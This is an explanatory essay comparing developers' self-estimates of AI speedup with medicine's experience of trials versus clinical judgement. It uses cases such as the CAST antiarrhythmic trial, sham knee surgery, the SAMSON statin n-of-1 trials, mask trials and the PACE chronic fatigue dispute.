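The developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to save them time, but they were slower with it. A difference in tasks can't explain this gap, because their forecasts and their logged times covered the same list of tasks. With only one list, uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks are the same number, so the developers can't have been right about one while the trial measured the other. They also can't have been thinking of value, because their forecasts were in units of time.

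The slowdown also conflicts with the theory behind the ranking. Cunningham and Whitfill assume that AI never makes a task take longer. That is reasonable only if people stop using AI whenever it doesn't help, and these developers often kept using it anyway.

Kwa attributes part of their error to inexperience with AI, which would make it less of a worry for people who have now used agents daily for a year. That may be so, but in Yu and colleagues' experiment, frequent users predicted no better than others. Tasks that are new to the user may be even harder to judge. The 2025 developers had years of practice fixing bugs in their own projects by hand, so they had some basis for estimating how long that took. Someone who says her app would have taken three months without AI has probably never built one without it.

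## Why does medicine rank trials above clinical experience?

Doctors, like programmers, can't see what would have happened had they acted differently, but they long relied on their own judgement. Randomised trials were still unusual in 1960, but by the early 1990s hardly any new drug reached patients without one. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Guyatt, Cairns et al., 1992) argued that doctors' everyday decisions should also draw on evidence from trials.

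### The 1992 manifesto

"Evidence-Based Medicine: A New Approach to Teaching the Practice of Medicine" opens with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old approach, a senior colleague tells the junior doctor that the risk is high, without giving a number, and she passes this on. In the new approach, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a library search. She finds a study that puts the risk at 43% to 51% within a year, and she can tell him that it will probably fall below 20% once he has gone 18 months without a seizure. The senior colleague was right that the risk was high, but he didn't know from experience how high it was or when the patient could stop worrying.

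The group objected to treating intuition, unsystematic experience or an explanation of how a treatment should work as enough to justify using it. But they considered experience crucial, especially for diagnosis, and expected that nobody would ever adequately test many parts of medical practice. They also thought a doctor needs to understand the biology of a disease to judge whether a trial's result applies to her patients. Most of those patients would not have been in the trial, because they are too old, too sick or have some other illness.

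According to *History of Medicine* (2013), only two article titles used the phrase "evidence-based medicine" in 1992, but by 1997 more than 1,000 articles had used it. Some doctors feared that the approach would reduce them to following recipes. *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't* replied that it combines outside evidence with the doctor's expertise and the patient's choice.

The manifesto could cite no long-term trial showing that patients do better when their doctors practise this way. Its authors admitted this and didn't expect anyone to run such a trial. Their best evidence was that family doctors from a medical school that taught the new approach knew more about current guidelines on high blood pressure than graduates of a traditional school. Otherwise they had only a rationale, and they conceded that compelling rationales had often proved misleading. This was broadly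 consistent with their position, because they had never told doctors to wait for a trial before believing anything. When good evidence is missing, a doctor has to use weaker evidence and hold her conclusion less firmly.

### How GRADE rates evidence

The simplest evidence hierarchies are fixed rankings, with expert opinion at the bottom and trials near the top. Taken literally, they place a careless trial above an excellent observational study, which is one reason philosophers have criticised hierarchies. Reviewers using the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) treat the type of study only as a starting point. They rate the certainty of all the evidence on a particular outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low.

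In the version that Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Core GRADE 4*, trials start at high and non-randomised comparisons at low. Case series, which follow treated patients without comparing them with anyone, almost always end up at very low. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) list in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*:

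- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws such as a lack of blinding or many missing results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies involved different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones that matter.
- Imprecision: there is too little data to pin the effect down.
- Publication bias: researchers or companies have held back unfavourable results.

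Publication bias can make even a large number of trials misleading. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published report would have found 48 apparently positive trials and three negative or questionable ones.

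Reviewers also consider raising the rating of evidence by one level if sound non-randomised studies show that a treatment or habit at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if the risk changes more than fivefold. Hidden differences between the groups seldom produce effects this large by themselves. For example, babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

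Reviewers may also raise the rating when larger doses have larger effects, but this is riskier. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

Some treatments never needed a formal comparison. Before insulin, patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, almost always did badly. With insulin, they did so much better that nobody thought a study worthwhile. Even a case series can give high-certainty evidence of some harms. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were hospitalized with a perforated bowel within 30 days. The researchers needed no comparison group because a perforated bowel is otherwise very rare over such a short period.

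In both cases, doctors could trust what they saw because they already knew roughly what would have happened without the treatment. GRADE's thresholds for rating evidence up because of a large effect apply to measured differences between groups. They don't apply to a person's own estimate, even a large one, such as that AI makes her three times as fast.

### Why experience alone can mislead

Supporters of the ranking argue that even an excellent doctor who pays close attention would get many treatments wrong.

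The patients a doctor sees are not a fair sample. Those who do well on a drug come back for more, while those who do badly may try another doctor. She also chooses whom to treat, so treated patients may already have been healthier or sicker than untreated ones. GRADE starts non-randomised studies at low certainty because such differences can remain even after researchers adjust for everything they measured.

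Many illnesses also improve by themselves. People tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, so many will feel better in two weeks whatever the doctor prescribes. Patients who expect a treatment to help may feel better because of that expectation, and those who expect side effects may notice more aches. A plausible account of how a drug works may be right about one step but wrong about what happens next.

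More experience doesn't fix these problems. A doctor who has treated a thousand patients has seen a thousand cases with the same bias, and she'll probably be more confident than she was after ten.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

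The trial's design favoured the drugs, because the researchers first tried them on each patient and randomised those whose extra beats the drugs had controlled, 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits. Any doctor would have said the treatment was working for these patients. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the relative risk as 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

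A doctor would have found this very hard to notice in her own practice. If she had 20 such patients on the drugs, she would expect one or two deaths in ten months, with a one-in-five chance of seeing none (0.923²⁰ ≈ 0.20). Since her patients had all had heart attacks, a death or two would not have surprised her. Fainting, angina and other non-fatal problems were about as common on placebo, so they would not have alerted her either. On the heart monitor, she would have seen that the drugs were working as intended.

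*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. These observations could show that the drug sometimes caused harm, but not whether it killed more people than it saved. Even after the first trial result, the researchers continued to test the theory with a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial early too because of higher mortality.

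GRADE would count fewer extra heartbeats as indirect evidence, because patients care about staying alive and the heartbeats only stand in for that.

CAST is also a warning against applying a trial's results too broadly. Its researchers wrote that they did not know whether the results applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors later applied them to many heart conditions the trial had not studied.

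### A sham operation on the knee

A heart monitor can't measure pain, so doctors have little choice but to ask the patient. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) tested an operation that surgeons were performing more than 650,000 times a year, at about $5,000 each. In studies without a comparison group, about half the patients reported relief. Surgeons had two plausible explanations. Some credited flushing the joint, which they thought washed out painful debris and inflammatory enzymes, and others credited trimming torn and loose tissue.

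Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients to flushing alone, flushing and trimming, or a fake operation. The surgeon learned each patient's assignment from an envelope opened in the operating suite. For the fake operation, he made three small cuts in the skin, asked for all the usual instruments, moved the knee about and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of flushing, but put nothing into the joint. Patients then spent the night in hospital with nurses who didn't know which procedure they had had. Two weeks later, about 13% of those who had had real surgery and about 14% of those who had had the fake one guessed that theirs was fake, so the deception had worked.

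After two years, average knee pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 in the sham group, 53.7 after flushing and 51.4 after flushing and trimming. Most of the confidence intervals ruled out a benefit large enough for patients to notice. The only clear differences favoured the sham group. Two weeks after surgery, for example, patients in the trimming group took 56 seconds to walk 30 metres and climb up and down some stairs, compared with 48 seconds in the sham group.

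The patients did feel better. On a separate scale for arthritis pain, the sham group's average fell from 59.5 before the procedure to 47.9 two weeks later, and after two years it was 52.5, still below where it started. A surgeon who remembered many grateful patients remembered correctly, but he was wrong to think that his work inside the joint had helped them. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from expectation and how much would have happened anyway, because it had no group that went without both the real and the sham procedure.

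The trial has other limits. Nearly all the patients were men, and 44% of those eligible refused to take part, so the volunteers may have had unusual faith in surgery. One surgeon did all the operations, though he was also the surgeon for a professional basketball team, so poor technique is unlikely to explain the result. Even in the flushing-only group, he removed a torn piece of cartilage if it was unstable enough to interfere with the joint, so the trial is not evidence for leaving such tears untreated.

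### Real symptoms, mistaken cause

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects. Earlier placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants had found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. But an average from other people is unlikely to reassure patients who have had muscle pain on a statin. The SAMSON trial (first reported by Wood, Howard and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each patient's symptoms on a statin with the same patient's symptoms on a placebo.

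It enrolled 60 people who had abandoned statins because of symptoms that came on within two weeks. Each received twelve one-month bottles in random order: four held a statin, four held an identical placebo and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable, and could stop a month's tablets early if they couldn't bear them. The fuller report, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), gives these averages:

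| Type of month | Average symptom score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

The researchers summed this up in a "nocebo ratio". A nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm. BMJ's *Do statins cause muscle symptom side effects?* (2021) compares it to feeling itchy on hearing that someone close to you has nits. The ratio is the rise in symptoms on placebo divided by the rise on statins:

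(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

So about 90% of the extra symptoms that people had on statins also appeared when the tablets contained no statin.

A participant who said "I ache" was describing something real. If she said she ached more when she took the tablets, she was probably right, since scores were about twice as high in statin months as in months without tablets. But she was wrong to blame the drug itself, and however honest and observant she was, she could not have discovered that without an identical-looking placebo for comparison.

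Doctors usually test whether a statin is causing symptoms by having the patient stop taking it and seeing whether the symptoms go away. In the SAMSON trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions with the statin and on 60% with the placebo. Quick relief is therefore not evidence that the statin caused the symptoms. Howard and colleagues add that people tend to stop when they feel worst and restart when they feel well. Symptoms that come and go by themselves will then seem to follow the tablets, which makes the patient more certain of the wrong explanation.

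The researchers had planned to work out a ratio for each participant and average the ratios. But some people had about as many symptoms without tablets as with statins, so their ratios meant dividing by a number near zero. The planned method gave a useless 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On a statistician's advice, the researchers instead pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio, which gave the 90% figure. Changing a main outcome after participants have begun to finish is normally a reason for suspicion, but it matters little here because the three averages in the table show the same thing without any ratio.

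The result does not rule out statins causing symptoms in some people. SAMSON tested one moderate dose and left out people whose symptoms take longer than two weeks to appear, and five participants withdrew because of severe symptoms. HCPLive's *Do N-of-1 Studies Prove Statin Muscle Complaints Are Bogus?* objects that researchers must recruit the right kind of patient before concluding that the muscle symptoms aren't real for some people. *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain* reviews another blinded trial, in which 9.4% of people on a high dose had muscle pain after six months, compared with 4.6% on placebo. Statins also cause serious muscle disease in about one in 10,000 people a year.

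Participants went through their own results with a doctor and a nurse, and six months after the trial, half were back on statins, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of intolerable symptoms. There was no comparison group without this discussion, so it's unclear how many would have restarted anyway.

### Trials in one person

SAMSON was a series of "n-of-1" trials, in which a single patient switches repeatedly between treatments in random order. Each trial can guide that patient's care, and together the trials give an average for the group. A larger series, *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (2021), gave 200 people three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo, in random order. On a ten-point scale, muscle symptoms were 0.11 points lower with the statin than with placebo (confidence interval −0.36 to 0.14).

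The repetition is what lets one person learn something. Suppose a patient has one statin month and one placebo month, and the statin month is worse. That would happen half the time even if the statin did nothing. With four months of each, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight are statin months, so the chance that her four worst months would all be statin months by luck is 1 in 70. With three of each, it is 1 in 20. (In a trial of 60 people, about one would still get the 1-in-70 pattern by luck, so a single striking case isn't proof.)

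The method works only for some treatments. The effect has to appear soon after the treatment starts and wear off soon after it stops, or it will carry over from one period into the next. SAMSON's months with empty bottles helped to check for this carryover. If the statin's effects had lingered long enough to explain the high placebo scores, they should have raised the scores in the empty months too. The condition also has to last long enough for several comparisons. The method can't be used for a knee operation, which is irreversible, or to show a patient that a drug could kill her, which was the danger in CAST.

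Patients also need a schedule fixed in advance and a record made at the time. Above all, they need blinding if the outcome is something they feel. Without the placebo months, SAMSON would still have been carefully randomised, with daily records and repeated periods, but it would have found that symptoms doubled on statins, and most readers would have blamed the drug.

The coin-toss trial that a programmer could run on herself is an n-of-1 trial with tasks instead of months as the treatment periods. The assistant's effect on one bug mostly ends when she fixes it, though what she learns from it carries over to the next. She can't be blinded to whether she has an assistant, but she could be blinded in a comparison of two AI models. A colleague could put both behind the same chat window and switch between them at random, so she would not know which one she was using until she had finished.

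## When has inside knowledge rightly changed the reading of a medical trial?

Philosophers and statisticians have objected to ranking trials above other evidence, and patients and doctors have disputed the results of particular trials. Some of these critics knew things that the researchers had missed or left out of their reports.

### Can randomisation balance every cause?

The philosopher John Worrall argued that randomisation can't do what its admirers often claim, which is to make the two groups alike in everything except the treatment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

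1. Trials deserve special trust only if randomisation balances every other cause of the outcome, known or unknown.
2. For any single cause, the chance of a bad imbalance may be small.
3. There are indefinitely many possible causes.
4. So the chance that at least one is out of balance may be high, and trials don't deserve special trust.

Many small chances of a bad imbalance do add up to a large chance of at least one. If 20 unrelated causes each have a 5% chance of being badly imbalanced, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be.

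The first premise is the weak one. Maziarz objects in *Does randomization assert the balance across trial arms?* that a trial doesn't need perfect balance, because its purpose is not to produce a perfect estimate. Only the combined effect of all the other causes matters, and that effect has limits. Suppose patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, and a trial has 100 people in each group. The chance difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is true whether ten causes or ten million produce the variation, because the 15 points already include all their effects. The confidence interval allows for a difference of this size.

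Deaton and Cartwright agree that only the net effect matters, but they point out that one important cause, such as a gene variant, could still be badly unbalanced in a particular trial, and the interval would not show it. Someone who suspects bad luck therefore has to name a cause and compare the groups on it. The possibility that some unknown cause is unbalanced applies equally to every trial, so it gives no reason to doubt one result more than another.

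The medical statistician Senn (2013) accepts much of what Worrall wrote, including that trials can't supply all the evidence medicine needs, but thinks Worrall went too far. Worrall himself saw randomisation as useful for stopping doctors from choosing who gets the treatment. Other rules that leave the doctor no discretion would do that too.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright's criticism applies even to a perfect trial. Whether a treatment that worked in the trial will work for other people depends on what she and Deaton call support factors, the conditions a cause needs to have an effect. For example, a television left on can burn a house down only if the wiring is faulty or something nearby can catch fire.

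Deaton and Cartwright's main example is paying poor families on condition that they send their children to school. If the payments raise attendance by 25 percentage points in villages with a working school nearby and do nothing elsewhere, the average gain in a trial will be 20 points in a region where 80% of villages have such a school, and 5 points where only 20% do. Both figures are correct, but a government could not tell from either trial alone why they differ. Among 29 real estimates that Deaton and Cartwright cite, the effect on attendance ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points, though all but four were positive.

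Repeating the trial doesn't solve the problem if every repeat is done under the same conditions. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, but on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. A trial of the farmer's visits would have misled her just as badly, because she didn't know why people keep chickens.

Local people often have knowledge of this kind. The economist Jean Drèze, who has long experience of India, told Deaton and Cartwright that when a foreign agency arrives with plenty of money to run a trial, a lot tends to be going on besides the treatment. An outsider would not see that from the published average. But anyone who dislikes a result can say that their town is different. The objection becomes useful when they say what is different, for instance that the nearest school has no teacher, and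 explain why the treatment needs one.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that the health sciences base causal claims both on evidence that the outcome changes with the supposed cause, which a trial can show, and on evidence that some mechanism links the two. The University of Kent, where Williamson works, describes the thesis as a claim about what establishing a cause typically requires, so it allows exceptions. The thesis led to EBM+, a project whose members want reviewers to assess evidence of mechanisms alongside trials.

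Evidence about mechanisms and evidence about outcomes cover each other's weaknesses. Knowing how a treatment works makes it less likely that a correlation comes from a hidden third cause. The treatment may still do more harm by some other route, which measuring the outcome can reveal. Supporters of the usual hierarchy can point out that a good trial already deals with hidden causes, which is mostly right for the people in the trial. But a doctor deciding whether the result applies to a patient with failing kidneys also needs to know how the body clears the drug.

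How much anyone has to know about the mechanism is less clear. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous on this and other points, and defends two weaker versions while rejecting the stronger ones. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If they had needed a full explanation of the mechanism, rather than just good reason to think there was one, they could not have said that aspirin worked.

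The philosopher Jeremy Howick and others reply that reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record in medicine. They would give it weight only if the whole mechanism is well established, from the treatment to an outcome that patients care about. The drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats, but the people who took them died more often. Even a good chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 59%, and that ignores any other effects the treatment may have.

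Howick's condition is demanding, but it still allows knowledge of mechanisms to be used for the more modest purpose of criticizing a trial. Someone who knows that a drug takes six weeks to act can object to a four-week trial without proving that the drug works.

### Masks in the laboratory and in Denmark

In laboratory tests, masks hold back many of the particles that carry the COVID-19 virus, but trials of masks during the pandemic were disappointing. DANMASK-19, a Danish trial in the spring of 2020, enrolled 6,024 adults and advised half of them, chosen at random, to wear surgical masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks had caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the rest. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* gives the odds ratio as 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23. The advice might therefore have cut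 the odds of infection by as much as 46% or raised them by as much as 23%.

Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, asked why health authorities had demanded trials of the drug hydroxychloroquine but not of masks. Many people had wanted it for COVID-19 until trials found that it did harm and no good. The challenge is fair, since hydroxychloroquine's supporters were also sure that it worked.

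Supporters of masks answered by pointing to how the trial worked. It tested the effect of advising people to wear masks, and only 46% of those advised said they had worn them exactly as instructed. It also measured infections only among the participants. *Face masks and COVID-19* argues that widespread mask-wearing helps a community partly by making infected people less contagious, a benefit DANMASK-19 could not have detected however large it was.

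Both objections are correct, and anyone can check them against the trial's design. But neither turns the result into evidence that masks work. As a rough adjustment, if only the people who followed the advice exactly got any protection, scaling up the effect gives an odds ratio of about 0.65 for wearing a mask properly. That suggests a larger benefit, but the confidence interval also widens, to between about 0.26 and 1.57, so the trial is no more conclusive than before.

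The laboratory tests have a gap as well. They show that masks stop particles, but inferring that fewer people will fall ill requires assuming that people wear masks where they would otherwise catch the virus. *Face masks and COVID-19* itself reports that Hong Kong had several epidemics although nearly everyone wore masks from January 2020. Most of the big clusters began in places where people take masks off, such as restaurants and bars, and a lot of transmission happened within households.

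In 2023, Jefferson and colleagues pooled the trials of masks in the community for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Most of the trials predated COVID-19. The relative risk of flu-like or COVID-like illness was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09), and the reviewers concluded that masks probably made little or no difference. Many people took this to mean that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate, because the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses and its results were inconclusive.

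A health ministry that can only give advice needs to know what advice achieves, including how many people will ignore it. For that purpose, low adherence is part of the answer, not a flaw in the trials. But for a person deciding whether to wear a well-fitting mask on a crowded bus, the laboratory evidence deserves more weight.

### Effects too large for bias to explain

Some treatments work so well that their benefit is clear without a trial. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to work out how large an effect has to be for this to be true. They divided the rate at which patients improved during treatment by the rate at which they improved without it, and called the result the rate ratio.

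One of their examples began with a child who had a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss": the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out at once. If it had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of treatment, the calculation is:

rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

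(The 0.5 replaces the zero successes beforehand, to avoid dividing by zero.) Because people are more likely to report successes than failures, Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of cases rather than relying on a single success. They found a series in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children, and thought this enough to recommend the method without a trial.

What happens without treatment matters a great deal. A bead that hasn't moved for two hours will probably stay put for the next ten seconds, and a birthmark that hasn't changed in ten years probably won't fade in the next three months. Asthma and migraine, by contrast, come and go by themselves. If doubt remains about a birthmark, Glasziou and colleagues suggest photographing it every three months and asking people who don't know the treatment date to pick the best picture. This would check the patient's impression without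 randomising anybody.

"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" proposes trusting an effect without a randomised trial if the rate ratio is above 10 and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Simulations suggest that hidden differences between patients would have to be implausibly large to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement and calls for more research on it. It contrasts these large effects with those reported for hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors and the ratios were only about 2.

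Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to a newborn baby's blood outside the body, falls between these extremes. Its inventors understood the lung disease they were treating, and in their early work deaths fell from 80% to 20%. They still felt obliged to run a trial, in which each success with a treatment raised the chance that the next baby would receive it. One baby received conventional care and died, and eleven received ECMO and lived. That didn't satisfy everyone, so researchers ran another trial, in which four of ten babies died with conventional care and none of nine died with ECMO.

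Deaton and Cartwright take this case from Worrall and use it to argue that randomising can be unethical when it ignores what people already know. The inventors seem to have been right that ECMO saved lives, and five babies died in the conventional-care groups. But a fall in the death rate from 80% to 20% is a ratio of 4, well short of 10, and the inventors' figure for deaths without ECMO looks too high. The second trial was to stop giving a treatment after four deaths. If 80% of babies had died under conventional care, the fourth death would have come after about five babies, but it came after ten. The inventors knew their machine better than anyone, but like everyone else they had to estimate how many babies would have died without it.

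### Who agrees to jump?

The parachute is the usual example of a treatment that needs no trial. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched the medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and jokingly suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine organise one and take part in it. The joke works against anyone who accepts only trials as evidence, a position that was never in the 1992 manifesto. It doesn't help defend an ordinary treatment, because very few treatments work as well as parachutes.

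Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran the trial and reported it in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. Sixty-four declined and the researchers judged five others unsuitable. The remaining 23 jumped from parked aircraft, at an average height of 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

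The parachute trial was also a joke, published in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*. The people who took part resembled those who didn't in age, sex, weight and fear of heights, so a reader who checked only those traits would have missed the difference in altitude. The people who stayed out were flying at about 9,100 metres, so they had the most to gain from a parachute and would not risk going without one. Yeh and colleagues warn that real trials can also lose the people with the most to gain when doctors or patients already believe in a treatment. Studies of AI may lose developers who refuse to work without it in the same way.

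Readers can check this explanation by comparing the altitudes of the people who took part and those who stayed out. Altitude determines the benefit, and the two groups differed enormously. Without such a comparison, "the people who would benefit stayed out" could be used to explain away any disappointing trial.

### Patients against the PACE trial

People with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME, have severe fatigue that exertion usually makes worse. PACE, a British trial with 641 participants, compared four kinds of care. All participants could see a specialist doctor, and one group received only that. The second group also had graded exercise therapy, in which patients gradually increase their activity. The third had cognitive behavioural therapy, which addressed their fear of activity and beliefs about the illness, and the fourth learned to pace themselves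 within their limits. In 2011, the investigators reported that exercise and cognitive therapy had reduced fatigue and improved physical function more than the other two kinds of care.

Many patients didn't believe it. They said exertion made them ill, often a day or two later and for days at a time. They also rejected the theory behind the two therapies, which was that patients had lost fitness through inactivity and mistook the normal effects of exercise for disease.

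By itself, a patient's account of relapsing after exercise has the same weakness as the accounts of SAMSON's participants before that trial. The critics made more progress when they turned to the chronic fatigue trial's documents. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) compared the published results with the protocol, the plan the investigators had published in 2007, using data obtained through a freedom of information request. One of the critics, Tom Kindlon, belonged to an Irish patients' association.

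The investigators had relaxed their definition of recovery. On a 100-point scale of physical function, patients had to score 65 or less to enter the trial. The protocol required at least 85 for recovery, but the published analysis required only 60. A patient could therefore join with a score of 65, get slightly worse, and still meet this part of the definition. The definition had other parts, including a fatigue score and the patient's own rating of overall health, but the investigators had loosened those too. They had also replaced the protocol's definition of improvement with an easier one. Wilshire and colleagues worked out the results under the original definitions:

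| Outcome after a year | Cognitive therapy | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |

This leaves the claim that over a fifth of patients recover with these therapies unsupported. The evidence that the therapies help patients improve is stronger. About ten more patients in every hundred improved with either therapy than with medical care alone, compared with about fifteen in the published version.

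Wilshire and colleagues found that the differences in improvement were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to appear significant by chance, so a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The trial protocol listed six, which lowers the threshold to 0.008, and the p-values were 0.015 for cognitive therapy and 0.010 for exercise. The trial's investigators thought it more appropriate to correct for two, and both p-values fall below the resulting threshold of 0.025. The choice of correction doesn't change how much patients improved, so "no effect" is too strong a summary of the reanalysis.

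### The investigators' reply

In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) answered that they had changed the scoring of the main outcomes on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees and before anyone analysed the data. In *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) attributed the disagreement to different views of what a protocol is. They regarded it as a contract and thought the investigators treated it as a draft to improve on.

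The reply is reasonable for the main outcomes, where average scores can be more informative than a pass mark, but it is much weaker for recovery. Sharpe and colleagues preferred their later definition because its recovery rates agreed better with other research and with their clinical experience. They were defending the trial by appealing to experience, and choosing a definition partly by whether it gave the expected result. They added that, even in the reanalysis, recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies. That is true of cognitive therapy, at 7% against 3%, but hardly of exercise, at 4%.

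The critics' other main objection was that patients knew which therapy they were getting and rated their own symptoms. Wilshire and colleagues cite an analysis of trials in other conditions, in which patients who knew their treatment reported improvements 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who didn't. In PACE, measures that depended less on patients' judgement showed little improvement. People in the exercise group walked about 30 metres further in six minutes than those given medical care alone, though many in both groups skipped the test. The therapies had no clear effect on fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims.

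Sharpe and colleagues had a good answer to part of this. Before treatment began, patients had rated pacing as more credible than cognitive therapy and about as credible as exercise. If expectations had produced the results, pacing should have done well, but it did no better than medical care alone. Wilshire and colleagues respond that expectations could have changed later, because the manuals given to exercise and cognitive therapy patients described those treatments as effective, and the pacing group received no similar message. The ratings could reflect a small real benefit or a change in how patients described their symptoms, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

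After two and a half years, the groups no longer differed. The investigators pointed out that many people from the other groups had since received exercise or cognitive therapy and might have caught up. Wilshire and colleagues looked at those who had received no further therapy and also found no difference. Average physical function was between 62 and 65 for medical care, exercise and cognitive therapy. But these people had decided against more treatment, or hadn't needed it, so chance no longer determined who was in each group.

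### The guideline that changed

In 2007, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, recommended both therapies for mild and moderate cases. In 2021, it rated the evidence for them as low or very low certainty and reversed its advice on exercise. According to the patient charity Action for ME, doctors should no longer offer any programme that raises physical activity by fixed steps. Cognitive therapy remained available for managing symptoms and distress. The ME Association explains that NICE still allows an individual approach to exercise for patients who choose it.

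White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, accused the committee of eight errors. One concerned post-exertional malaise, the delayed worsening that patients describe. NICE now required this symptom for a diagnosis and marked down trials that had not required it for entry. White and colleagues objected that this devalued nearly thirty years of research, and added that PACE had found much the same results among participants who met a definition requiring the symptom.

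Here the patients' knowledge of their illness bears directly on the evidence. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025) notes that the trial's protocol defined post-exertional malaise as "feeling ill after exertion". This definition leaves out the delay before symptoms appear, the loss of function and how little exertion can trigger them. Many people feel ill after exertion, so an analysis based on this definition can't show how exercise affects those with the symptom NICE meant.

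The two sides also disagreed about harm. White and colleagues complained that NICE had preferred patient surveys and interviews to trials. They cited an analysis of ten trials in which people given exercise therapy were no more likely than the comparison groups to abandon treatment or to rate their health as worse afterwards. But more of the exercise patients dropped out of follow-up, 11% against 7%, and if they left because they felt worse, the trials would have missed some of the harm. In PACE, 8% of the exercise group had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission, compared with 4% of those given medical care alone. The surveys also have a selection effect, since people whom the therapy harmed have more reason to answer.

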